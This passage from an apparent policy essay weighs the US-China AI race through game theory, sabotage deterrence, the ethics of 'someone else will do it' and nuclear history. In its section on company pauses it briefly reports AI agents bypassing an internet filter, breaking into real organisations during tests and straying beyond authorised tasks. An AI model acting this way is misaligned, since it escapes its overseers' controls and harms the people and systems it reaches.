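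Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst Qi interviewed, said any front runner would call for a slowdown once its rivals began to close in. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, thought companies were using the danger of runaway AI as cover for investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, said Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others". These views don't refute Amodei's evidence of danger, but they suggest that Beijing will judge a proposal by its terms rather than its author's sincerity.

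Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race describes the conflict more precisely. A country pauses once C, the cost it assigns to losing control of AI, passes a threshold. The table uses their formulas for a winner-take-all prize, with σ at 0.1.

| American lead | C above which America pauses even if China races | C above which China pauses if America does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
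| 0.4 | below 0 | 4.1 |

A longer lead makes American restraint much easier, as Amodei says, but it makes Chinese restraint harder. A country that expects to lose has less to protect, so the risk of a catastrophe deters it less. The New Indian Express concludes from the model that a follower stops racing when its fear of catastrophe grows, and that cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

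There is a reasonable argument on the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks talks are difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rival that had given up hope of winning might settle for an agreement that guaranteed it a share of the benefits. But it might instead feel the now-or-never pressure that Mulder describes. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might react this way if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

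The United States can probably pursue dominance and still cooperate with China where their interests overlap whoever is ahead. Neither country gains if terrorists get help with biological weapons, and either could be harmed by AI agents that escape the other's control. Guarding model weights against theft is also less hostile than a chip ban, because it takes nothing from China that it had a right to, while a ban takes away something it used to buy. A mutual limit on capabilities is much harder to combine with American dominance, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for verified limits, but "holding the line" rules that out.

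### Tit-for-tat

Two rivals who distrust each other can still cooperate if each responds to what the other does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very simple program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It cannot outscore the opponent it is playing, but it does well overall because it immediately rewards cooperation and punishes defection, no matter what happened in earlier rounds.

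Under conditional restraint, America would slow its AI development first, stay slow as long as China slowed too, and speed up again if China didn't. If America had misjudged China, it would have held back alone for one round.

Mistakes are a serious problem for this strategy. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, in which each country gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a country racing alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Suppose both play tit-for-tat and America wrongly concludes that China has cheated. America races in the next round, China copies it in the round after that, and the two go on taking turns. Another mistake can turn this into a race by both. If mistakes happen now and then, all four combinations become equally common in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Each country then gets an average of

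(3 + 0 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.25,

which is only slightly better than racing all the time.

Suppose America forgives a fraction g of apparent violations. A China that always raced would get 4 after each violation America forgave and 2 after each one it punished. Its average of 2 + 2g would be less than the 3 it could get by cooperating as long as g is below one-half. America could therefore forgive nearly half of all apparent violations, and so break most cycles of mistaken retaliation quickly, without making constant cheating worthwhile.

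### Osgood's small steps

Tit-for-tat needs someone to go first, which is hard when both sides are already racing. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this situation in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government using it would:

1. announce a small conciliatory step in advance and explain its purpose;
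2. invite the rival to take a matching step of its own choosing, without making this a condition;
3. carry out the step on schedule, in a form the rival can check;
4. continue with other small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing, keeping enough strength to defend itself throughout;
5. take larger steps if the rival responds, and answer any attempt to exploit them firmly but no more than necessary.

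Unlike a conditional pledge, this approach has one side act before the other has agreed to anything. Each step is too small to lose the race, whereas a unilateral halt could lose it. The approach combines well with Amodei's limit, since a side with a lead can absorb small losses.

Amodei's offer on outside evaluators is the closest recent example, although it was aimed at other companies. Anthropic announced the step, began it without conditions and asked others to match it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do so, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that advocated similar steps. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

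Nothing comparable has happened between Washington and Beijing. The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the autumn came from companies, were hard for outsiders to verify, and coincided with tighter American controls on computing power. A step that met Osgood's conditions might be a three-month delay to one very large training run, with neutral observers confirming that the chips were doing other work. Even a modest step could have effects inside China. Alexander notes that China has its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety, and suggests that visible American caution would help the people arguing for it.

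### What each side would have to see

Reciprocity depends on noticing what the rival has done before it is too late to respond. Suppose AGI has a probability h of arriving in any month, and cheating goes unnoticed for m months. With the payoffs above, the cheater gains 1 a month until the other side notices, then loses 1 a month because both race. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − h)^m > ½.

| Months before cheating is noticed | Highest monthly chance of AGI at which an agreement holds |
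|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 12 | 6% |

The table is optimistic because it leaves out any special prize for reaching AGI first, but it shows the value of faster detection as AGI gets closer. In Gan's scenario for the period in which AI takes over AI research, progress at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and about three months to do the rest. Inspectors who were three months late could miss the second half entirely.

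The evidence a rival needs depends on what the other country has promised. To verify a limit on computing power, it has to know how many chips the other country has and where they are. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Alexander thinks tags that report a chip's location and use would be a key technology for monitoring a pause. The same tags would make smuggling harder, so they would serve both cooperation and American dominance.

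A limit on what the chips are doing is much harder to check. The third level of Amodei's ladder is inspired by SALT, the American-Soviet agreements that capped missiles. A satellite can count missile launchers, but according to The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from outside. Amodei concedes that companies might get round limits on inputs.

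Capability is hard to measure even with access. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that current assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A laboratory might also discover a training method that makes the same chips several times as productive. The agreed limit would then allow a much more powerful model, with no visible change.

Embedded evaluators could see most of this, which is why Amodei regards them as the basis for verifying any promise about speed. Evaluators from a rival country would be harder to accept, because an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory isn't automating its research can also learn how it trains its models, and both governments are trying to prevent that kind of leak. Inspectors from neutral countries, or hardware that reported only the amount of computing in a training run, would reveal less but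 provide weaker verification.

These difficulties favour agreements that limit a few large, visible things, such as new data centres or the biggest training runs. They would leave gaps, but with a lead of several months, the United States could tolerate some cheating while it looked for more evidence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base restraint on fear rather than trust. They argue that great powers would sabotage each other's projects to prevent a rival from acquiring a superintelligence that could dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Attacks could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run. If those failed, the attacker could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. If both governments expect this, neither should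 rush to build superintelligence.

They believe this already describes relations between the AI powers and want to make it more stable. They propose that governments explain in advance which actions would lead to which response, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The scheme's advantage over the other options is that China would not have to accept Amodei's view of loss of control or trust an American promise. It would only have to dislike the prospect of American domination and be able to do something about it. Both countries could continue ordinary competition in AI.

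But a government needs the same information for sabotage as for an agreement. It has to recognise a dash for superintelligence while it is happening, and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile on a launch pad. If the line that triggers sabotage is vague, one side may cross it by accident or attack a harmless project. The damage may also be temporary, since a laboratory that keeps copies of its model elsewhere could lose a data centre and resume within months.

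Mutual deterrence also requires each side to stay vulnerable, but American companies have good reason to tighten their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the companies succeed, missiles may be the only credible threat left. If China ignored an American threat, Washington would have to choose between backing down and attacking a nuclear power. I would not want deterrence to be the first choice, though the possibility of sabotage may make both governments more willing to consider the other options.

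### Companies that stopped

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the danger from its models. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is Amodei's rule for countries, applied to a company seven months earlier. If every laboratory followed it, only one with a clear lead would pause, so in a close race none would.

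Companies stopped some of their work that summer, mostly because things had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

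OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as any testing or use that involved tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported.

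These pauses show that companies in fierce competition can stop important work without a promise from their rivals, which counts against the more fatalistic versions of the arms-race argument. But each company was responding to a specific failure of its own, and most of the pauses were short. They are better evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure after an accident than that they can do so out of general worry about AI.

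Rivals did not consistently follow. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's pause, although it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In China, chip restrictions delayed Zhipu and Moonshot that autumn, rather than any decision to match American restraint.

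Gan's model of three laboratories predicts something similar. When one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. The laboratory that slows down may lose less time than it expects, because its computing power keeps growing. Halving its research share delays its arrival from 18 months to about 22. But four months is a long time in a close contest, and Altman has said that OpenAI's slowdown was a real disadvantage.

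Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, a poor trade if the safety practices at the top are still inadequate. Evaluators have so far spread more easily than slowdowns, perhaps because a company gives up much less by using them.

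### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun with measures short of a slowdown. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

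ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House referred to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. Neither statement mentions a limit on development.

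In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, the US and China would first need rules requiring their main companies to report serious incidents to their governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and find technical staff to handle the reports. One likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

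Such a channel could help in a crisis. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether the United States was attacking China, and a quick, credible explanation might prevent retaliation. Regular reports of smaller incidents could also change how dangerous each government thinks AI is, which is the most important factor in several of the models. But neither government could learn from these reports whether the other was slowing down. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows.

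Both governments had scheduled their next exchange for November. On the 10th, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were due to meet on the 18th and 19th. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American rule restricting China's use of chips rented abroad took effect on the 19th, the second day of the meeting.

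Whether the exchange took place is unconfirmed. The incident channel was probably not working by early December, since Gong Ke was still urging the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

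## Whether "someone else will do it" justifies doing it

The payoff tables show when racing serves a country's own interest, but a policy can do that and still be wrong. Many people treat premise 1 as an answer to the moral question too. DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that in nearly every discussion of a pause, several people replied that if "we" don't build AGI, China will, and that nobody seriously challenged them. This turns a prediction about China into permission for the West. It could rest on any of three claims:

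1. Our building AGI makes no difference, because someone will build it anyway.
2. Our building it makes the outcome better, because otherwise someone worse would build it.
3. We are not to blame for the harm, because it would have happened without us.

An act that makes no difference to the outcome cannot improve it. Someone who says that China will build AGI anyway, but that an American AGI would be safer, is claiming that American work does make a difference, so they need evidence that American developers would be more careful. If American work made no difference, stopping it would do no harm. Its lack of effect might excuse the work, but wouldn't be a reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

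The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), republished in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In one example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could say the same, since there is always someone willing to take the job. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, would find it hard to refute.

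Glover thinks the usual retort, "what if everyone did that?", fails, and he draws on the philosopher David Lyons to explain why. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. Asking what would happen if everyone in his exact position accepted therefore gives the same answer as asking about him alone. Leaving out what others will do can lead to terrible advice. A state in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had.

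### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, invented the best-known case of this kind. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that he would rather have George partly because the job will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

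Williams thought a utilitarian, a consequentialist who aims at the greatest total welfare, would say George should obviously accept. He doubted that this was obvious. Many people believe that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and the utilitarian calculation gives that belief no weight.

The case closely resembles the arms-race argument. A reluctant developer faces a dangerous technology, a keener rival is ready to build it, and the developer would profit from going ahead. The resemblance is strongest for a researcher deciding whether to join an AI company. A whole country's situation differs in three important ways.

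George's laboratory has one vacancy, so if he refuses the job, another chemist will take it. But China will have its own AI projects whether or not America does, so an American halt would end some projects without necessarily creating new ones. Suppose each country's work carries an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. The total chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if both countries continue and 10% if only China does. American restraint would then remove nearly half the danger, even if China was certain to continue. It would remove less if China became more reckless alone, or if an American success would have made the Chinese projects harmless.

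George also adds only one worker to an established field, while a leading country may change the pace for everyone. If the leader slowed down, followers would have fewer new models to copy and perhaps less reason to hurry. Finally, the older chemist knows who will take the job if George refuses, but nobody knows as confidently what China would do if the United States stopped, and the evidence described earlier is mixed.

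Glover suggests checking the side effects of a refusal before accepting that it makes no difference. The scientist could instead do useful research that the other applicants might not do. His refusal might also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and kept campaigning against such work, people would think he was a hypocrite. Amodei has this problem when he calls for pacing while his company builds frontier models, and Chinese state media have been quick to point it out.

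Side effects don't always make refusal the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do better to accept the job. Glover notes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have mattered much more. The United States is like Russell, because every other government with an AI programme would notice if it held back.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. In a run on a currency, each sale reduces confidence and leads to further sales. AI investment may work similarly if each American programme makes the next Chinese one more likely. If so, a government that says its programme makes no difference has overlooked part of the programme's effect. Glover warns that it is hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

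### How much abstaining prevents

The effect of abstaining can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose a project would do harm H. If the developer abstains, someone else carries out an equally harmful project with probability p. The expected harm is then pH, so abstaining prevents

(1 − p) × H.

If there is a 90% chance that someone else will cause the same harm anyway, abstaining reduces the expected harm by 10%. The claim that abstaining makes no difference is exactly true only if someone else is certain to cause it.

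This way of counting follows a principle defended by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), that an act harms people only if they are harmed more than they would otherwise have been. He applies the same test to benefits. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. If you join the rescue, you can claim a share in saving a hundred lives, but the ten die needlessly, so Parfit concludes that you should save them instead.

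Replacements are rarely identical or immediate. Let k be the replacement's harm relative to the original project's, so that k is above 1 if the replacement is less careful. Let d be the share of the harm that the delay removes, for example by giving safety research time to advance. Abstaining then prevents this fraction of the harm:

1 − p × k × (1 − d).

The table shows the results when p is 90%. A negative figure means that abstaining makes the outcome worse.

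| The replacement is | Harm prevented if delay doesn't help | Harm prevented if delay removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as dangerous | 55% | 64% |
| Equally dangerous | 10% | 28% |
| 1.5 times as dangerous | −35% | −8% |
| Twice as dangerous | −80% | −44% |

When replacement is this likely, the result depends mostly on how careful the replacement is. If abstaining brings no useful delay, it backfires when the replacement is more than 11% more dangerous, and the delay in the table raises that threshold to 39%. If p were 50%, the replacement would have to be more than twice as dangerous for abstaining to backfire, even without a useful delay. George's older colleague therefore relies on two facts, that the other chemist will certainly take the job and that he will be more zealous. An advocate of racing needs the equivalent of both, including some evidence about which country's laboratories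 would be more careful.

Parfit calls it a mistake to ignore tiny probabilities when the stakes are enormous. Most people can disregard a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not disregard the same risk of killing a million. Even if a global catastrophe were 99% likely to happen anyway, the remaining 1% chance of averting it would deserve weight. A 1% increase in the chance of a Chinese victory would also deserve weight, so the principle doesn't favour either side in advance.

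### What several developers do together

An act may be wrong even if it makes no difference to the outcome. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. So the fact that a harm would have happened without us does not show that we are blameless.

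Kagan (2011) describes the general problem. If enough people act in a certain way, the result is bad, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. A consequentialist who judges each act separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

Sometimes each person makes a difference too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. A week later they return, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover argues that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm rather than none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, gives pollution as a common example. Some harms from AI, such as the spread of hacking tools or propaganda, may build up in this way. The first superintelligence to escape control would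 be more like the shooting, because one project would be enough to cause the harm.

Suppose five laboratories could each build such a system, and each one that has not promised to abstain has a 70% chance of building it, independently of the others.

| Laboratories that promise to abstain | Chance that nobody builds the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 30% |
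| 5 | 100% |

The first laboratory to promise not to build the system barely raises the chance of safety, while the last raises it by 70 percentage points. If only two countries could build the system, the first promise would raise the chance from 9% to 30%. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a better excuse for one of many companies than for one of two leading countries.

Parfit holds that people should do their part in helping others when they believe that enough of the group will do theirs. They should also consider whether they could persuade the group to do something better, and do so if they can. He does not conclude that everyone should abstain alone. He gives the spread of nuclear weapons as an example of a problem that is hard to solve without a world government. His principles imply that a country that can achieve little by stopping alone still has a duty to look for an agreement.

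Parfit also describes a case in which the excuse succeeds. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

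Defenders of racing in effect treat China as X and America as Y. But Y has this defence only because he would have left the man alone without the poison, and because his act saves someone. An American government could use the same defence if it would stop when China stopped and if its own work made the outcome better, so a government that would refuse even a reliable mutual halt could not use it. If each government would continue even if the other stopped, they are more like the two gunmen.

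Fairness gives another reason to hold back when others are already doing so. Lyons compares people who leave the work to others with men who don't help push a car. Glover replies that a man who doesn't push makes the others push harder, while someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off. The Pomona notes object that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. The AI case doesn't depend on that dispute, because a laboratory that speeds ahead while its rivals hold back burdens them by taking their customers and making their restraint more expensive.

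### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese developer can argue that American laboratories will continue whatever China does, that an American lead would leave China at America's mercy, and that China must therefore hurry. Laboratories within one country can also make this argument about each other. A new American laboratory can make it about older ones that it considers careless, and they can make it about the newcomer.

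This symmetry does not refute the claim that stopping alone would achieve little. Each country may be right that the other will continue, in which case both face the same dilemma.

A developer's claim that its participation makes the outcome better is easier to challenge, because two developers cannot each be safer than the other. Suppose each thinks its rival is twice as dangerous as itself. By the calculation above, each concludes that abstaining would increase the expected harm by 80%. If they are in fact equally dangerous, abstaining would reduce it by 10%. A developer that knows its rival is just as confident should trust its own comparison less, unless it has evidence that would convince a neutral judge.

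The Americans and the Chinese could both be right if each side only meant that its own lead would be better for its own country. But then neither side would give the rest of the world a reason to accept the danger.

Some evidence might convince a neutral judge, such as the safety tests on which Chinese models have done badly. In the replies to DMMF, one commenter suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Another asked whether someone in China could publish the opposite opinion on a Chinese forum without fear. The first commenter, who had taught at a Chinese university, answered that people there could probably discuss AI risk freely, though not criticise the Communist Party. Americans' greater freedom to criticise their government could help people catch dangerous mistakes, but it doesn't show that any particular American laboratory is careful.

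If America is blameless because China would have done it anyway, then China must also be blameless for the same reason. The two countries could then together cause a catastrophe for which neither was to blame, just as the two gunmen could each have used the other as an excuse.

Glover adds, partly as a joke, that when the no-difference argument is sound, "the fact sometimes should not be publicized." He worries that people who are self-interested or not very subtle will misuse it. In an arms race, publicising the argument also risks the self-fulfilling prophecy Werner describes.

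### Clean hands at other people's expense

Even if abstaining would make the outcome worse, a developer might still refuse to take part, on the ground that others may do wrong but he will not. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting lies come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover objects that someone who acts on it keeps his hands clean while other people will probably suffer for it. In the table's third row, a careful developer who withdraws raises the expected harm by 35%, and most of the people in danger had no say in his decision.

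The objection is strongest in another of Williams's cases, which Glover retells. A traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indian captives. If he shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. If he refuses, all twenty die. Williams said only that it wasn't obvious that the traveller should accept. Glover compares a man who let nineteen more people die to protect his integrity to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is being pulled out of a burning lake by an onion. When other sinners take hold of the onion, she kicks them away and shouts that it is hers, but it breaks and she falls back in.

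Williams (2022), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, answers that the charge of self-indulgence is about motive. A self-indulgent person cares more about his own virtue than about the people his choice affects. Saying "not through me" doesn't by itself show that motive. George might refuse because he hates chemical weapons, not because he admires himself for hating them. It also counts in his favour if he gives up a lot by refusing.

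Williams says that consequentialists can be self-indulgent too, when they care most about their image as people who do good. This is a useful warning for AI companies that believe only they can build AGI safely. If their real aim is to save the world, they should be just as pleased if an equally careful rival does it.

Still, a person with excellent motives can make a decision that leaves everyone worse off. Williams's answer is a better defense of the refuser's character than of his choice, and Glover thinks people often confuse the two. We can admire someone's loyalty or horror of killing and still think it led him to the wrong decision.

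Williams limits his discussion to reliable choices, in which it is beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to something worse. AI developers do not face a reliable choice, because nobody knows how China would respond to restraint or how dangerous its systems would be. Williams accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result must be to justify it, so anyone who wants to run a large risk of catastrophe needs strong evidence that a rival would otherwise do something worse. But he also calls it "a cop-out" to assume that reliable choices never occur, so opponents of racing cannot dismiss the possibility without looking at the evidence.

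He treats politics as a separate problem, because leaders act on behalf of people who expect results from them. A president who let China win only to keep his own conscience clear would be failing those people. But they would also suffer if Americans lost control of AI, so the president has a duty to compare the two dangers honestly, and that duty doesn't automatically favour racing. A single researcher has more freedom to refuse. If an equally careful colleague really would take the job at once, refusing does almost no harm to other people, so the objection that the researcher is harming them to keep his conscience clear no longer applies.

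## Comparisons with past arms races

Both sides of the AI debate appeal to history. Some supporters of racing want an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Their opponents prefer the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. Anyone can find a case that suits them, so it is fairer to ask the same five questions about each:

- Was the rival really racing? Premise 1 says that it is.
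- Did the leader's own work speed up the follower? If so, the rival was not acting "whatever the West does".
- Did coming first bring lasting power? Premise 3 is strongest if it did.
- Did the winner share the danger? Premise 4 depends on how much.
- Could each side see what the other was doing? If not, neither could check its fears or police an agreement.

### The atomic bomb

Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb for most of the time that the Allies thought it was. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, writes that fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects, but that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort. The fear was reasonable at first, because German chemists had discovered fission in 1938 and a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a large programme.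 But by the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists had learned that Germany would not get a bomb. They made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, to deter Hitler. Miller (2005) reproduces his reasoning that only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using such a weapon, so the Allies needed one too but would never have to use it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, remarking at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

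Miller calls Rotblat the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues hoped it would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues had no chance to debate them.

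The same thing could happen with AI. If it turned out that China was not racing, American companies and agencies would by then have other reasons to continue. Some of those reasons might be good, just as a scientist in 1945 could honestly believe that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. But that was a different argument from the one that had started the project, and it needed its own defence.

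The Soviet Union did eventually race, and American secrecy helped alert it. A New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb describes how a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists judged that a bomb was feasible.

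Even so, the Soviet effort stayed small until August 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash programme. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that the Soviet leadership saw the bombing as directed against them. Mateusz treats this and the space race as the two clearest cases of one country's project provoking a rival's. The dates support him. The Manhattan Project affected when Stalin got a bomb, but he would probably have wanted one eventually whatever the Americans did, because scientists everywhere knew about fission and he had received a proposal for a bomb programme three years before Hiroshima.

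Secrets stolen from the American project also helped Soviet scientists catch up, according to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) notice of Holloway's book. However, Weapons and Warfare rejects the popular belief that the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall simply gave Stalin the bomb. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors in a country devastated by war.

The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway notes that this was 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned, but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. American scientists' predictions were more accurate. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that most of those who worked on the bomb had expected the Soviets to need four or five years, and that the interval between the two countries' first tests was four years and six weeks. American officials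 had overestimated Germany's progress but underestimated the Soviet Union's, so the German case does not show that rivals are always further behind than they look.

For those four years the United States had a monopoly, a much longer lead than anyone now expects in AI. The monopoly brought only limited gains. While it lasted, communists took over Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union tried to force the Western allies out of Berlin, and Mao's army captured Beijing. Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to pressure him and, according to Holloway, became more stubborn in negotiations to avoid seeming weak. Truman sent bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis as a signal, though they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. But the monopoly did give Americans the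 confidence to promise to defend Western Europe.

A lead in AI might be easier to use than the American atomic monopoly was. Truman could hardly destroy Moscow over a dispute about Berlin, but a government could use better AI every day for espionage, research or propaganda without starting a war. The atomic monopoly is good evidence that a terrifying weapon doesn't automatically make a rival obey, but it is weaker evidence about a technology with many uses short of mass killing.

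### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, had to decide whether to build a far more destructive weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic explosion ignites a second, thermonuclear one, which designers can make almost as large as they like by adding cheap fuel. A commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a weapon that would obliterate 100 square miles or more. Supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the Soviets would eventually build one and that America would become a second-class power at best if it held back.

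The commission's scientific advisers disagreed. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, chaired the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an "all-out" effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They still supported other nuclear weapons work, and recommended studies of how to make more bomb fuel, smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, and tests of "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. They wanted to give up one especially dangerous line of work and speed up others, much as someone today might want better AI for medicine and cyber defence but oppose a rush to build superintelligence.

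The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They answered the argument about the Soviets by saying that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that America could retaliate with its atomic bombs if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they proposed a kind of conditional restraint, combining an American statement with an invitation to other nations to pledge not to build it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect another country's preparations once these had led to a test.

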